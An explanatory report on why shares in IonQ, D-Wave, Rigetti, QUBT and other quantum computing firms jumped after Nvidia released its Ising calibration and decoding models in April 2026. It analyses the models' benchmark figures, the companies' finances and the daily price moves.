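# The rise in quantum computing shares after Nvidia launched Ising in April 2026

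## The quantum companies and their shares before the launch

On 14 April 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released Ising, a family of open AI models that help engineers tune quantum processors and correct their errors. Over the five trading days beginning that day, shares in four quantum computing companies (IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantum Computing Inc.) rose by roughly 30 to 60 per cent, although Nvidia had bought nothing from them. By December the shares had lost those gains. Traders often call Quantum Computing Inc. by its ticker, QUBT, because its name is also the name of the field.

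### Qubits and errors

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which may be single atoms, particles of light or tiny superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a weighted combination of both until someone measures it. The weights for a group of qubits form a list of numbers that doubles in length with each added qubit: two numbers for one qubit, four for two, about a million for twenty. One operation can change the whole list at once, but reading the machine yields only a single string of 0s and 1s. The programmer therefore has to arrange the operations so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, including simulating molecules and breaking some common codes. A large, reliable quantum computer should solve these problems much faster than any ordinary one.

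Quantum computers are unreliable because heat, stray fields and slightly mistimed control signals disturb their qubits, and the errors accumulate. Reliability is usually measured by two-qubit gate fidelity, roughly the share of operations on a pair of qubits that come out right. Rigetti (2026) reported a median of 99 per cent on its 108-qubit machine. At that rate, a calculation with 100 such operations finishes without an error about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and one with 1,000 does so about once in 23,000 attempts. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), IonQ claims the record, 99.99 per cent. At that fidelity, a calculation with 1,000 operations succeeds nine times in ten, but one with 100,000 succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts, and the calculations that chemists and code-breakers want to run need millions or billions of operations.

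Engineers address this in two ways, calibration and error correction. Calibration means measuring and adjusting a processor so that its operations make as few errors as possible. Error correction deals with the errors that still occur. Engineers spread the information of one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly make check measurements on them. An ordinary computer then uses the results to work out which errors have occurred, which is called decoding. Nvidia built Ising for calibration and decoding.

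### The listed companies

A pure-play quantum company is a listed company whose business is almost entirely quantum technology. IBM, Google and Microsoft also build quantum computers, but they are so big that quantum news barely affects their share prices. An investor who wants to bet on the field therefore tends to buy a pure play. There are only a handful of these companies, and six of them matter for the events of April.

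IonQ, the largest of the companies by revenue, uses charged atoms trapped in electric fields as qubits. According to Duke University's *IonQ and Evolv go public* (2021), it joined the New York Stock Exchange on 1 October 2021 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a business to merge with. IonQ's revenue tripled in 2025, partly because it bought other companies. Excluding those acquisitions, revenue grew by nearly 80 per cent.

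D-Wave and Rigetti also went public through SPAC mergers in 2022, Rigetti on Nasdaq in March and D-Wave on the New York Stock Exchange in August. D-Wave develops annealing systems, mainly for optimisation problems such as scheduling, and gate-model systems, which run more general quantum programs (The Quantum Insider, *D-Wave Reports 179% Revenue Jump in 2025 as Bookings Accelerate*, 2026). Its sales are uneven, and D-Wave's *FY 2025 Revenue Increased 179% Year over Year* (2026) attributes most of the 2025 rise in gross profit to the sale of a quantum computer. Revenue in the last quarter was only $2.8 million. Rigetti makes its qubits from superconducting circuits, which are less accurate than IonQ's trapped atoms but, by Rigetti's account, about a thousand times faster. Its revenue fell by a third in 2025, and it has since taken a single order from an Indian state research centre, worth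 about $8.4 million, that exceeds its total sales for 2025.

The other two were new to the stock market. Infleqtion uses uncharged atoms in its quantum computers and in products it already sells, such as atomic clocks and sensors for defence. It joined the New York Stock Exchange in February 2026 after a SPAC merger, and MarketBeat (2026) put its cash after the listing and that month's financings at more than $550 million. Xanadu, a Toronto company whose computers use light, also listed through a SPAC and had traded on Nasdaq and the Toronto exchange only since 27 March. Xanadu (2026) described itself as the first listed pure-play photonic quantum computing company, a description that depends on excluding QUBT. BetaKit's *Xanadu stock trades halted five times on TSX in two days* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day in Toronto at around C$16, then traded near C$10 until they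 more than quadrupled in the week of the launch.

The companies' results for 2025, in millions of US dollars, were as follows.

| Company | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 130.0 | 633.7 | 510.4 |
| Infleqtion (2026) | 32.5 | 35.3 | 31.8 |
| D-Wave | 24.6 | 100.4 | 355.1 |
| Rigetti | 7.1 | 84.7 | 216.2 |
| Xanadu | 4.6 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| QUBT | 0.7 | about 51 | 18.7 |

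All six companies had operating losses larger than their revenue. Their net losses are harder to interpret because several of them have issued warrants, which entitle the holder to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price. When the share price rises, the company's liability for the warrants grows, and it must book the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Warrants account for $270.5 million of D-Wave's net loss and $150.6 million of Rigetti's. When the share price falls, the liability shrinks and the company books a gain. IonQ lost $228.6 million on operations in the fourth quarter of 2025 but reported a net profit of $753.7 million, because its warrant liabilities had shrunk by $949.6 million. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to a pure-play quantum company's business than its net result, which depends heavily on its own share price.

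### QUBT

QUBT has the least revenue of the six and is the hardest to classify. The company dates from 2018, and when it moved up to Nasdaq in July 2021 from a market for smaller companies, it still counted itself among "pure-play quantum software companies" (Quantum Computing Inc., 2021). A year later it turned to hardware by merging with QPhoton, a firm working in photonics, the use of light to compute, measure and communicate.

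Quantum Computing Inc.'s main computer is the Dirac-3, an optimisation machine that runs at room temperature in an ordinary server rack. According to the company's *Form 10-K* (2026), light travels round a loop in which energy losses push the photons towards whichever state loses the least, and that state represents the answer. The machine therefore makes use of its environment, which most other designs try to shut out. It is hard to see what the Dirac-3 would gain from Ising, since Nvidia's models address the calibration and decoding of fragile qubits that engineers are trying to shield from such losses.

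The rest of QUBT's product range is broad for such a small company. It offers reservoir computers (a type of neural network, here built in hardware, for tasks such as predicting time series), a laser ranging system, a vibration sensor and a prototype for authenticating users on a network. It also makes optical chips from thin-film lithium niobate, a crystalline material, at a small plant in Tempe, Arizona. At the end of 2025 it had 72 full-time employees and five part-time contract staff, not counting those at Luminar Semiconductor, a maker of lasers and light detectors that QUBT bought for $110 million in February 2026.

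Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT) had revenue of $682,000 in 2025, up from $373,000 the year before, according to Stock Analysis' *Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT)* (2026). That was less than $9,000 per employee. Quantum Computing Report puts its operating expenses at $51.1 million. The net loss was much smaller than the expenses because QUBT, which raised more than $1.5 billion during 2025, earned interest on its cash. In the fourth quarter, according to Quantum Computing Inc. (2026), it earned $13.6 million in interest, nearly seventy times its revenue of about $198,000.

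QUBT's share price looks less extreme when its cash is taken into account. On 28 April, two weeks after the launch, its 224.5 million shares traded at $8.59, giving the company a market value of $1.93 billion, more than 2,800 times its 2025 revenue. QUBT had ended 2025 with about $1.52 billion in cash and investments, and would have had some $1.4 billion left after paying for Luminar. That was close to three-quarters of its market value. The remaining $500 million or so was the value investors placed on its technology and prospects.

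A company's float is the part of its shares that is free to trade, which excludes the stakes that founders and other insiders hold on to. QUBT's directors and executives owned about 12.4 per cent of its shares, and the chief executive, Yuping Huang, held most of that. This left a float of at most about 197 million shares.

### The slump before April

Speculation in quantum shares had peaked half a year before the launch. Kawa (2026), in *15 months after crippling quantum computing stocks, Nvidia has sent the industry*, dates the peak to October 2025, both for trading in call options and for most of the shares that small investors favoured. A call option is a contract that gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. It costs far less than the share and expires worthless unless the share rises above the fixed price, so heavy buying of calls suggests that people are gambling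 on a quick rise. Pessimism can be measured by short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold because they expect the price to fall.

Shares in Rigetti and D-Wave each fell by more than 30 per cent in November, according to a Benzinga report listed by Stock Analysis. Institutions bought $750 million of new QUBT shares in the fourth quarter at about $20.17 each. By 28 April, after the Ising rally, the shares were worth 57 per cent less.

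The shares fell further in early 2026. Quartz (2026) reported during the launch rally that D-Wave was still down roughly 20 per cent since January and Rigetti about 15 per cent, even after D-Wave had gained 50 per cent that week and Rigetti more than 20 per cent. These rounded figures imply that D-Wave lost nearly half its value between the start of January and the eve of the launch, and Rigetti about 30 per cent. Much of the rally therefore only returned the shares to where they had been a few months earlier.

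Little of this came from bad news about the companies. In February IonQ reported 2025 revenue 20 per cent above the midpoint of its forecast, and D-Wave said its orders since New Year had already passed its total for all of 2025. Kawa writes that breakthroughs, sales and acquisitions "haven't mattered much" to the shares in 2026. That is slightly too strong, since the four jumped for a couple of days in late February, around the time of IonQ's results, but the jump did not last. The companies were not running out of money either, because they had sold shares while prices were high. At the end of 2025 IonQ held $3.3 billion in cash and investments, D-Wave $884.5 million and Rigetti $589.8 million.

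Investors had become less willing to take risks. Kawa blames the war in the Middle East for speeding up a retreat from expensive shares that investors had bought for their theme, and quantum shares fit that description about as well as any. Together the six companies took in just under $200 million in 2025, while Quartz put the value of the biggest companies in the field at around $31 billion. No plausible growth over the next year or two would close that gap. Investors who buy at such prices are paying for profits that might arrive once error-corrected machines exist, and there is no agreement on when that will be. Xanadu is aiming for fault-tolerant operation, in which calculations stay correct despite errors, by 2028. QUBT warns its shareholders that a broad advantage over ordinary computers "may take years or decades to be realized, if it ever is".

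This makes the shares sensitive to both the return investors require and the date they expect profits. Investors discount a future profit by dividing it by one plus the yearly return they require, once for every year they have to wait. If a company will earn $1 billion in a single year, fifteen years from now, that profit is worth $239 million today to an investor who requires 10 per cent a year. If a war makes the same investor nervous enough to want 12 per cent, the figure drops to $183 million, a loss of almost a quarter, whereas a profit due next year would lose less than 2 per cent of its value. The expected date matters just as much. At 10 per cent, bringing the profit forward from year fifteen to year twelve raises its value today by a third, to $319 million, even if the company has sold nothing more in the meantime. Opinions about the date can change on very little evidence. In January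 2025, quantum shares fell sharply after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that very useful quantum computers were probably a couple of decades away.

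## What Nvidia released and what its performance figures mean

Ising is free software that Nvidia released on 14 April under a licence that allows commercial use. The release includes the trained models, code for retraining the decoders, a benchmark and worked examples. A quantum company can run all of it on its own computers, so measurements of its processor stay in house. In the launch release, Nvidia (2026) promised decoding "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate than traditional approaches", and Jensen Huang said AI was becoming "the operating system of quantum machines".

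The two parts of the Ising family have little in common besides the name. Ising Calibration is a large model that interprets plots from experiments. Ising Decoding, to which all the headline figures apply, consists of two very small neural networks that process the check measurements of an error-correcting code.

### Ising Calibration

A quantum processor's settings go out of date because the frequency at which each qubit responds and the strength of the pulse needed to flip it both drift. Correcting one setting can also make another inaccurate. Calibrating each qubit takes dozens of experiments, according to *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which Nvidia and its partners presented the model and a benchmark for it.

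One common experiment finds the right pulse strength. An engineer sends a qubit pulses of increasing strength and plots how often it is then measured as 1. The points should trace a wave, and the first peak marks the pulse that turns a 0 into a 1. Usually a program fits a curve to the points to find the peak. But if all the pulses were too weak, the plot shows only the start of a wave, and the program may still return a number, which will be wrong. An experienced engineer would see the problem from the plot and repeat the experiment with a wider range of strengths.

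Nvidia wants Ising Calibration to take over the job of reading these plots. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and it has 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nvidia made it by training Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on synthetic calibration plots. A separate program, the agent, operates the processor. It runs an experiment and passes the plot to the model with a description of a good result. The model returns a verdict, such as "no signal", and a better range to try if one is needed. The agent then changes the settings and repeats the experiment until the processor meets its specification.

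Nvidia says this cuts calibration from days to hours. QCalEval tests only how well a model interprets finished experiments, so its scores cannot confirm that claim. It contains 243 samples, 186 of them simulated, with six questions about each, the last of which requires a diagnosis. The scores at launch, out of 100, were as follows.

| Model | Average, no examples | Diagnosis, no examples | Diagnosis, with examples |
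|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration | 74.7 | 75.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 72.3 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 68.8 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 67.8 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 64.6 | 61.3 | 81.4 |

On its developer blog, Nvidia advertised leads of 3.27 per cent over Gemini, 9.68 per cent over Claude and 14.5 per cent over GPT-5.4. The lead over Gemini is equivalent to 2.4 points. On the diagnosis question, Nvidia's model gave ten more correct answers than Gemini out of 243. This is still a respectable result for a model that a laboratory can run itself. Nvidia's training also made a large difference, since the original Qwen model averaged only 55.5.

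The last column shows how the models did when Cao and colleagues placed a labelled example of each possible outcome before the plot in question. The general models gained between 19 and 29 points on diagnosis, while Ising lost 33 points. Working laboratories have such examples because they keep the plots from earlier calibrations. On these results, a laboratory that uses such examples would do better with Gemma 4, which is also free to download. The comparison dates from early April 2026 and used the versions of the commercial models available then.

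### The surface code and the decoders

Nvidia designed its launch decoders for the surface code, a common error-correcting code in which the physical qubits form a square grid. Data qubits hold the information, and the check qubits between them each compare up to four neighbouring data qubits without revealing the value they store. When a data qubit flips, the results of the checks next to it change. The checks can also give wrong results, so the machine repeats them. The decoder therefore receives a block of results with two dimensions of space and one of time.

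The size of the grid sets the code distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without triggering any check. A grid of distance *d* has *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 check qubits, so one logical qubit takes 337 physical qubits at distance 13 and 1,921 at distance 31. Rigetti's 108-qubit machine has enough qubits for one logical qubit at distance 7.

The logical error rate is the chance that the logical qubit is wrong after decoding, usually stated per round of checks. It depends on the distance and on the physical error rate, which is the chance that a single operation fails. A bigger grid makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, and less reliable if it is above it. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's own paper on the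 decoders, puts the threshold at about 0.7 per cent.

PyMatching, the standard open-source decoder, pairs up the checks whose results changed to find the most likely set of errors that caused the changes. It slows down sharply as the number of changed checks rises. This is a problem for superconducting processors, which can finish a round of checks in about a microsecond. If decoding takes longer than that, unprocessed results pile up, and the delay can grow exponentially during a calculation.

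Most errors are isolated and easy to identify from the checks around them. The Ising decoders remove these before PyMatching starts, which is why Nvidia calls them pre-decoders. They work in three steps:

1. The network applies the same small calculation at every point of the block, taking into account only a limited neighbourhood. This is 9 units wide in the fast model and 13 in the accurate one.
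2. It predicts which data qubits and which checks went wrong, and the software corrects for them.
3. PyMatching receives whatever remains unexplained, including long chains of errors that do not fit into the neighbourhood, and makes the final decision.

The network takes the same time regardless of the number of errors, and it leaves less for PyMatching to decode. Because the calculation is local, engineers can train a network on a small grid and use it on a much larger one. The fast model has about 0.9 million parameters and the accurate one 1.8 million. Ising Calibration has almost 20,000 times as many parameters as the accurate model.

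### "2.5x faster and 3x more accurate"

None of the tests behind the launch produced both of these figures. The table gives the gains over PyMatching alone, first from Nvidia's developer blog and then from Chamberland and colleagues. A value below 1 means adding the network made performance worse.

| Test | Model | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog: distance 13, 0.3% physical errors, 104 rounds | Fast | 2.5× | 1.11× |
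| Same | Accurate | 2.25× | 1.53× |
| Paper: distance 13, 0.3%, one block of 13 rounds | Fast | 0.91× | 0.91× |
| Same | Accurate | 0.76× | 1.32× |
| Paper: distance 31, 0.3%, one block of 31 rounds | Accurate | 1.97× | 3.02× (extrapolated) |
| Paper: distance 31, 0.6%, one block of 31 rounds | Accurate | 3.42× | 3.21× |

"More accurate" here means fewer logical errors. At distance 13, the fast model, which is the source of the 2.5 figure, removes only about 10 per cent of them, and the accurate model removes about 35 per cent. The threefold gain is for the accurate model at distance 31, on a grid with nearly six times as many qubits as at distance 13. That gain is extrapolated, because logical errors at that size and a physical error rate of 0.3 per cent are so rare that simulations hardly ever produce one. Chamberland and colleagues simulated distances from 5 to 21 at that rate. The accurate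 model's gain ranged from 1.17 to 1.90 and was 1.31 at distance 21. It could reach 3 by distance 31, but that claim needs better support.

The last row of the table shows one model exceeding both headline figures in one setting. But that setting has a physical error rate of 0.6 per cent, which is close to the threshold, where error correction achieves little and a company would not choose to operate. Nvidia's headline is more confusing than exaggerated. Some coverage was less precise than the headline. Tom's Hardware, for example, attributed both gains to "the decoder" and left out the words "up to".

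The speed figure depends on how long the test runs. Nvidia's *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026) explains that the company got the 2.5 figure by decoding 104 rounds in eight blocks of 13, with the network on one of its latest graphics processors (GPUs) and PyMatching on an ordinary processor. GPUs work best when they can do many calculations at once. On a single block, running the network takes more time than it saves PyMatching. A long run is closer to a real calculation, but the time for a single block also matters, because at some steps the quantum computer has to wait for the decoder's answer. Even in the 104-round test, the fast model needed 2.1 microseconds per round, about twice what a superconducting machine would allow. Nvidia projects 0.11 microseconds per round with 13 GPUs working in parallel.

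Nvidia's accuracy figures for the fast model are hard to reconcile. According to the blog, the model removes a tenth of logical errors, but in the short-block test it adds to them. The difference may come from the length of the run or the simulated noise. The model's download page, Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast* (2026), advertises a reduction of "at least 2x", but the best result for this model in the paper's tables is 1.44x.

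The results also depend on which mode of PyMatching is used for comparison. PyMatching has a slower, more accurate mode that accounts for errors which trigger several checks together. This mode made more logical errors when Chamberland and colleagues combined it with networks of the size Nvidia released than it did alone. Combining it with a larger network of 43 million parameters reduced the errors, but only up to distance 13. All of these tests used simulated errors, not a quantum processor.

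### Later tests and versions

There is little evidence from outside Nvidia. Quantum Computing Report writes that a laboratory at the University of California San Diego tested the pre-decoder and found significant gains on surface codes. However, the university was one of the adopters Nvidia named at launch. The same researchers looked into applying the method to bivariate bicycle codes, which protect more logical qubits with the same number of physical ones. Companies that choose these codes would need different decoders from those Nvidia released in April.

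For calibration, the closest thing to an outside assessment is *Vibe Calibration* (2026), a June paper about an AI agent that set up a 112-qubit superconducting processor. The paper describes Nvidia's model as a tool for analysing one plot at a time, and does not compare scores because its own model does a different job. Writing for Nvidia in October, Briski (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that the Finnish company IQM was calibrating its processors with Ising. Briski also claimed that specialised models outperform large general ones, but gave no figure for this.

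Nvidia added a decoder for colour codes in July 2026. These codes need more qubits than surface codes to store information but make logical operations easier. At distance 31 and a physical error rate of 0.3 per cent, Nvidia reports 347.7 times fewer logical errors than Chromobius, the existing open-source decoder, and a 7.3-fold gain in speed. The 347.7-fold figure is so large partly because colour codes had lacked good decoders, and it applies only to very large grids. The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Says AI Decoder Achieved up to 347 X Cut* (2026) reports that speed and accuracy both begin to improve at around distance 13.

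Ising has strong competition, some of it from Nvidia itself. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit 2 decodes surface codes up to distance 11 in under a microsecond per round with near-optimal accuracy. The paper also presents a decoding algorithm that Nvidia released in November, outside the Ising family. Nvidia advertised it as decoding up to 13,000 times faster for research on error correction.

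### The adopters

At launch Nvidia named twelve users of each part. It described the calibration model as "already in use" and the decoders as "being deployed".

| | Ising Calibration | Ising Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Atom Computing, Conductor Quantum, EeroQ, Infleqtion, IonQ, IQM, Q-CTRL | EdenCode, Infleqtion, IQM, Quantum Elements, SEEQC |
| Universities and laboratories | Academia Sinica, Fermilab, Harvard, Lawrence Berkeley, UK National Physical Laboratory | Cornell, Sandia, UC San Diego, UC Santa Barbara, Chicago, Southern California, Yonsei |

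Of the six pure-play quantum companies, Nvidia names Infleqtion for both parts of Ising and IonQ for calibration only. It names D-Wave, Rigetti, QUBT and Xanadu for neither. Nvidia did not say what IonQ does with the calibration model or how much it uses it, and QCalEval has no experiments on trapped ions, the kind of qubit IonQ uses. Of QCalEval's 243 samples, 198 concern superconducting qubits, 30 neutral atoms (Infleqtion's technology) and 15 electrons on helium. However, Nvidia does list ions among the technologies that informed the training data.

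Anyone can download Ising, including companies that are not on the list. Rigetti's superconducting processors are the type that QCalEval covers best, and they are fast enough to need fast decoding. Their median error rate on two-qubit operations is the larger obstacle. At 1 per cent, it is above the surface code's threshold of roughly 0.7 per cent, so even a perfect decoder would not make a larger grid of qubits worthwhile.

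D-Wave's annealers are a poor match for a more basic reason. An annealer's qubits start in an easily prepared state, and the machine gradually changes the forces on them until they settle into a low-energy arrangement that represents the answer. It does not run a sequence of operations with rounds of checks in between, so there is no surface code to decode. Annealers do need calibration, but QCalEval includes no annealing experiments. The name can be confusing because an annealer finds the lowest energy of an Ising model, the model of magnetism after which Nvidia named its software. Nvidia's Ising does not solve such problems. D-Wave's newer gate-model machines could in principle use it. Xanadu's light-based machines do run operations and need error correction, but Nvidia does not name light among the technologies behind the calibration model.

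### From free software to revenue

Nvidia's launch release mentions no payments between Nvidia and Ising's adopters. Ising can increase a quantum company's revenue only through better machines or lower costs.

Ising could most directly raise a quantum computing company's earnings by shortening calibration, because a processor cannot run customers' programs while engineers are adjusting it. If a machine spends 24 hours a week on calibration and Ising cuts that to four, the hours available for sale rise from 144 to 164, or by 14 per cent. The company earns more only if customers want the extra hours, though it may also save on engineers' time. Better settings could also reduce errors and make the machine easier to sell. These gains are useful for a company such as IonQ, but small compared with a rise of tens of per cent in its market value.

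Decoding will take longer to make money, because it requires machines that run error-corrected calculations on a commercial scale. Its value can be estimated by the number of physical qubits it saves. As a rule of thumb, raising the distance by two divides the logical error rate by the ratio of the threshold to the physical error rate, here 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Going from distance 13 to 15 requires 112 more physical qubits per logical qubit. The accurate model's gain of 1.53 is worth about half that step, so it saves roughly 56 physical qubits for each logical qubit, which uses 337 at distance 13. That would be a substantial saving in a machine with a thousand logical qubits, but none of the six companies has such a machine to sell.

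A company that calibrates faster with Ising gains little over rivals who download the same files, and competition may force companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. Ising could still help the whole industry by making useful quantum computers arrive sooner, which would raise the present value of every company's distant profits. Nvidia's launch figures do not include an estimate of how much sooner.

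Nvidia can earn money from Ising more directly because it designs and optimises the models for its own GPUs. The models work with CUDA-Q, its software platform for programs that combine quantum and ordinary processors, and NVQLink, which connects the two kinds of hardware. During error correction, the quantum computer's controller collects the check results and sends them over NVQLink to a GPU, which runs the pre-decoder. PyMatching then completes the decoding on an ordinary processor, and the correction returns to the controller. Nvidia announced NVQLink in October 2025 and made it publicly available in March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026).

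InfoQ (2026) contrasts this open approach with that of IBM and Google, whose machine-learning tools for error correction are often tied to their own hardware. Ising works with many makers' quantum processors, but a company that builds its control system around it will probably keep buying Nvidia's GPUs. In September, Nvidia released another free product, a software layer for programming error-corrected machines. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's CUDA-Q Logical Layer Is Staking a Quantum Claim* describes this layer as an extension of Nvidia's "CUDA lock-in model". Infleqtion and IQM were among its first users. Nvidia is their supplier, so wider use of Ising would add to their spending on its chips well before it led to sales of error-corrected computers.

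## How far the shares rose, day by day

QUBT closed at $7.27 on Monday 13 April 2026, the day before Nvidia released Ising, and at $9.83 the following Monday, a gain of 35.2 per cent over the five trading days of the launch week. Slightly different periods give gains of 29, 32 or 36 per cent.

### QUBT

| Date | Close | Change on the day | Shares traded (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 10 April | $7.06 | +4.13% | 7.9 |
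| Mon 13 April | $7.27 | +2.97% | 7.2 |
| Tue 14 April (launch) | $8.11 | +11.55% | 23.2 |
| Wed 15 April | $9.40 | +15.91% | 43.7 |
| Thu 16 April | $9.44 | +0.43% | 33.7 |
| Fri 17 April | $9.57 | +1.38% | 22.1 |
| Mon 20 April | $9.83 | +2.72% | 19.7 |
| Tue 21 April | $9.41 | −4.27% | 18.0 |

These figures come from Investing.com's *Quantum Computing Inc (QUBT)* (2026), which lists the sessions in order but without a date on each row. The dates can be worked out from two other sources. AlphaQuery's *Quantum Computing Inc. (QUBT)* (2026) gives a close of $9.57 on 17 April, and Arc Quantum's newsletter *IonQ +20%. D-Wave +16%. Rigetti +11%. The Super-Cycle Is Back* (2026) gives a close of $8.11 on 14 April, up 11.55 per cent.

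A shareholder made 35.2 per cent in the launch week, although the five daily gains add up to only 32.0 per cent, because each day's percentage applied to a price that the earlier gains had already raised. On 15 April, for example, the shares rose 15.91 per cent from the previous close of $8.11, a gain of $1.29. The same percentage of Monday's $7.27 would have been $1.16. The total comes from multiplying the daily growth factors: 1.1155 × 1.1591 × 1.0043 × 1.0138 × 1.0272 = 1.352. A later fall of 26 per cent would wipe out the whole gain, because it would apply to the higher price.

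Most of the rise came on 14 and 15 April. QUBT gained $2.13 in those two sessions, 93 per cent of its rise up to Friday and 83 per cent of its rise over the launch week. Someone who bought at the close on 15 April and sold at the close on 21 April made one cent a share. Someone who bought on the morning after the launch also gained less than the change in closing prices. QUBT opened well above its previous close on both days, at about $7.60 on 14 April and at $8.55 on 15 April, so more than a third of the two-day gain came while the exchange was shut.

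Based on the April count of about 224.5 million shares, QUBT's market value rose by $478 million in two days and by $575 million over the launch week, from $1.63 billion to $2.21 billion. Using the later count of 226.35 million in Equibles' *QUBT · Quantum Computing Inc* (2026) would change these figures by less than 1 per cent. The week's increase was more than 840 times the company's 2025 revenue.

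Subtracting the company's roughly $1.4 billion in cash and investments, which the launch did not affect, from its market value makes the percentage increase larger still. By this rough measure, the value investors put on its technology and prospects more than tripled, from a little over $200 million on 13 April to about $800 million on 20 April.

On Monday, before the launch, 7.2 million QUBT shares traded, slightly below the average of 8.0 million for the ten sessions ending that day. Volume tripled on Tuesday and reached 43.7 million on Wednesday, six times Monday's level. It stayed high on Thursday, when the shares opened at about $9.77, fell to $9.01 and closed only four cents higher than on Wednesday. About 142 million shares changed hands over the launch week, equal to 72 per cent of a float of at most 197 million. Short-term traders may have bought and sold the same shares many times,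 so this does not mean that most of the company's owners changed.

### IonQ, D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion

IonQ gained the most of these four, although Xanadu, which more than quadrupled, outdid them all. Their closing prices, in dollars, were as follows.

| Date | IonQ | D-Wave | Rigetti | Infleqtion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 29.76 | 14.65 | 15.13 | 12.59 |
| 14 April | 35.77 | 16.97 | 16.87 | 14.12 |
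| 15 April | 43.25 | 20.81 | 19.11 | 15.00 |
| 16 April | 44.68 | 21.52 | 19.45 | 15.57 |
| 17 April | about 46.1 | 21.69 | about 19.9 | 17.42 |
| 20 April | about 48.7 | 21.66 | about 19.1 to 19.5 | 16.00 |
| 21 April | 46.28 | 20.36 | 18.25 | 15.01 |

Stoculator's *D-Wave Quantum Inc. (QBTS)* (2026) and ChartExchange's *Infleqtion, Inc* (2026) have complete daily records for those companies. The prices for IonQ and Rigetti come from several sources. AJ Bell's *Rigetti Computing (RGTI)* (2026) has Rigetti's close on 13 April, and Barchart (2026) has both companies' closes on the day of the launch, when IonQ rose 20.19 per cent and Rigetti 11.50 per cent. Dividing IonQ's launch-day close of $35.77 by 1.2019 gives its close the day before. The closes for the next two days are from Batycka's *Quantum Computing Stocks Surge After NVIDIA Ising Launch* and Smith's *Stock Market Today, April 16*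 (2026). Those for 21 April are from AlphaQuery's *IonQ, Inc. (IONQ)* (2026) and *Rigetti Computing, Inc. (RGTI)* (2026).

The approximate prices are estimates, and IonQ's are based on two short market notes written during trading. *IonQ slides as quantum rally fades amid valuation concerns* (2026) gives a price of $44.27 on 20 April, down about 3.9 per cent, which implies a close of about $46.07 on Friday 17 April. *IonQ slides as new analyst coverage meets post-rally profit-taking* (2026) gives a price of $46.94 on 21 April, down about 3.7 per cent, which implies a close of about $48.74 on 20 April. If both are right, IonQ was down almost 4 per cent at one point on 20 April and finished the day up almost 6 per cent. Other quantum shares also recovered that day, which makes such a large swing more plausible. D-Wave fell by 5 per cent during the session but closed within three cents of Friday's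 price, and QUBT went from a 3 per cent loss to a gain.

EODHD's *Rigetti Computing Inc (RGTI NASDAQ) stock market data APIs* (2026) lists Rigetti at $19.96 on 17 April, up 0.5 per cent. That is 2.6 per cent above the previous day's close of $19.45, so it may be an after-hours price, with the 0.5 per cent rise measured from an official close of about $19.86. The range for 20 April assumes that Rigetti fell on 21 April by about as much as the other four companies, which lost between 4.3 and 6.2 per cent.

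The prices give these gains from the close on 13 April, in per cent:

| Company | To 15 April | To 17 April | To 20 April (launch week) | To 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 45.3 | about 55 | about 64 | 55.5 |
| D-Wave | 42.0 | 48.1 | 47.8 | 39.0 |
| QUBT | 29.3 | 31.6 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Rigetti | 26.3 | about 32 | about 26 to 29 | 20.6 |
| Infleqtion | 19.1 | 38.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |

D-Wave and Rigetti, like QUBT, made most of their gains in the first two sessions. Infleqtion traded most heavily on 17 April, when 34.7 million shares changed hands, nearly three times as many as on 15 April. Its price reached $21.28 that day, 37 per cent above the previous close, before finishing at $17.42. Infleqtion had already risen 41 per cent between 30 March and 13 April, more than it gained in the launch week.

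The order of the gains bears little relation to how useful Ising was to each company. Infleqtion, the only one of the five that Nvidia had named as a user of both parts of Ising, rose the least in the first two sessions. D-Wave, whose annealers cannot use Ising's decoders, gained more than twice as much.

All of these shares remained far below their highs of the past year. According to Baselight's *Quantum computing stocks surge in lockstep* (2026), IonQ was 49 per cent below its peak of $84.64 after the close on 15 April, and D-Wave was 55 per cent below its peak of $46.75. Rigetti was 67 per cent below the year's high of $58.15 listed by AJ Bell. At the end of the launch week, QUBT was 62 per cent below its high of $25.84.

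### Why reports of the gains disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Measured conventionally, from one Friday's close to the next, QUBT rose 35.6 per cent that week, from $7.06 to $9.57. This includes a gain of almost 3 per cent on Monday 13 April, before Ising was out. From Monday's close to Friday's, the rise was 31.6 per cent. D-Wave rose 52.2 per cent from Friday to Friday, close to the 50 per cent Quartz reported for the week, and 48.1 per cent from Monday to Friday. Monday's close is the better starting point for judging the response to the launch because it was the last closing price before the news.

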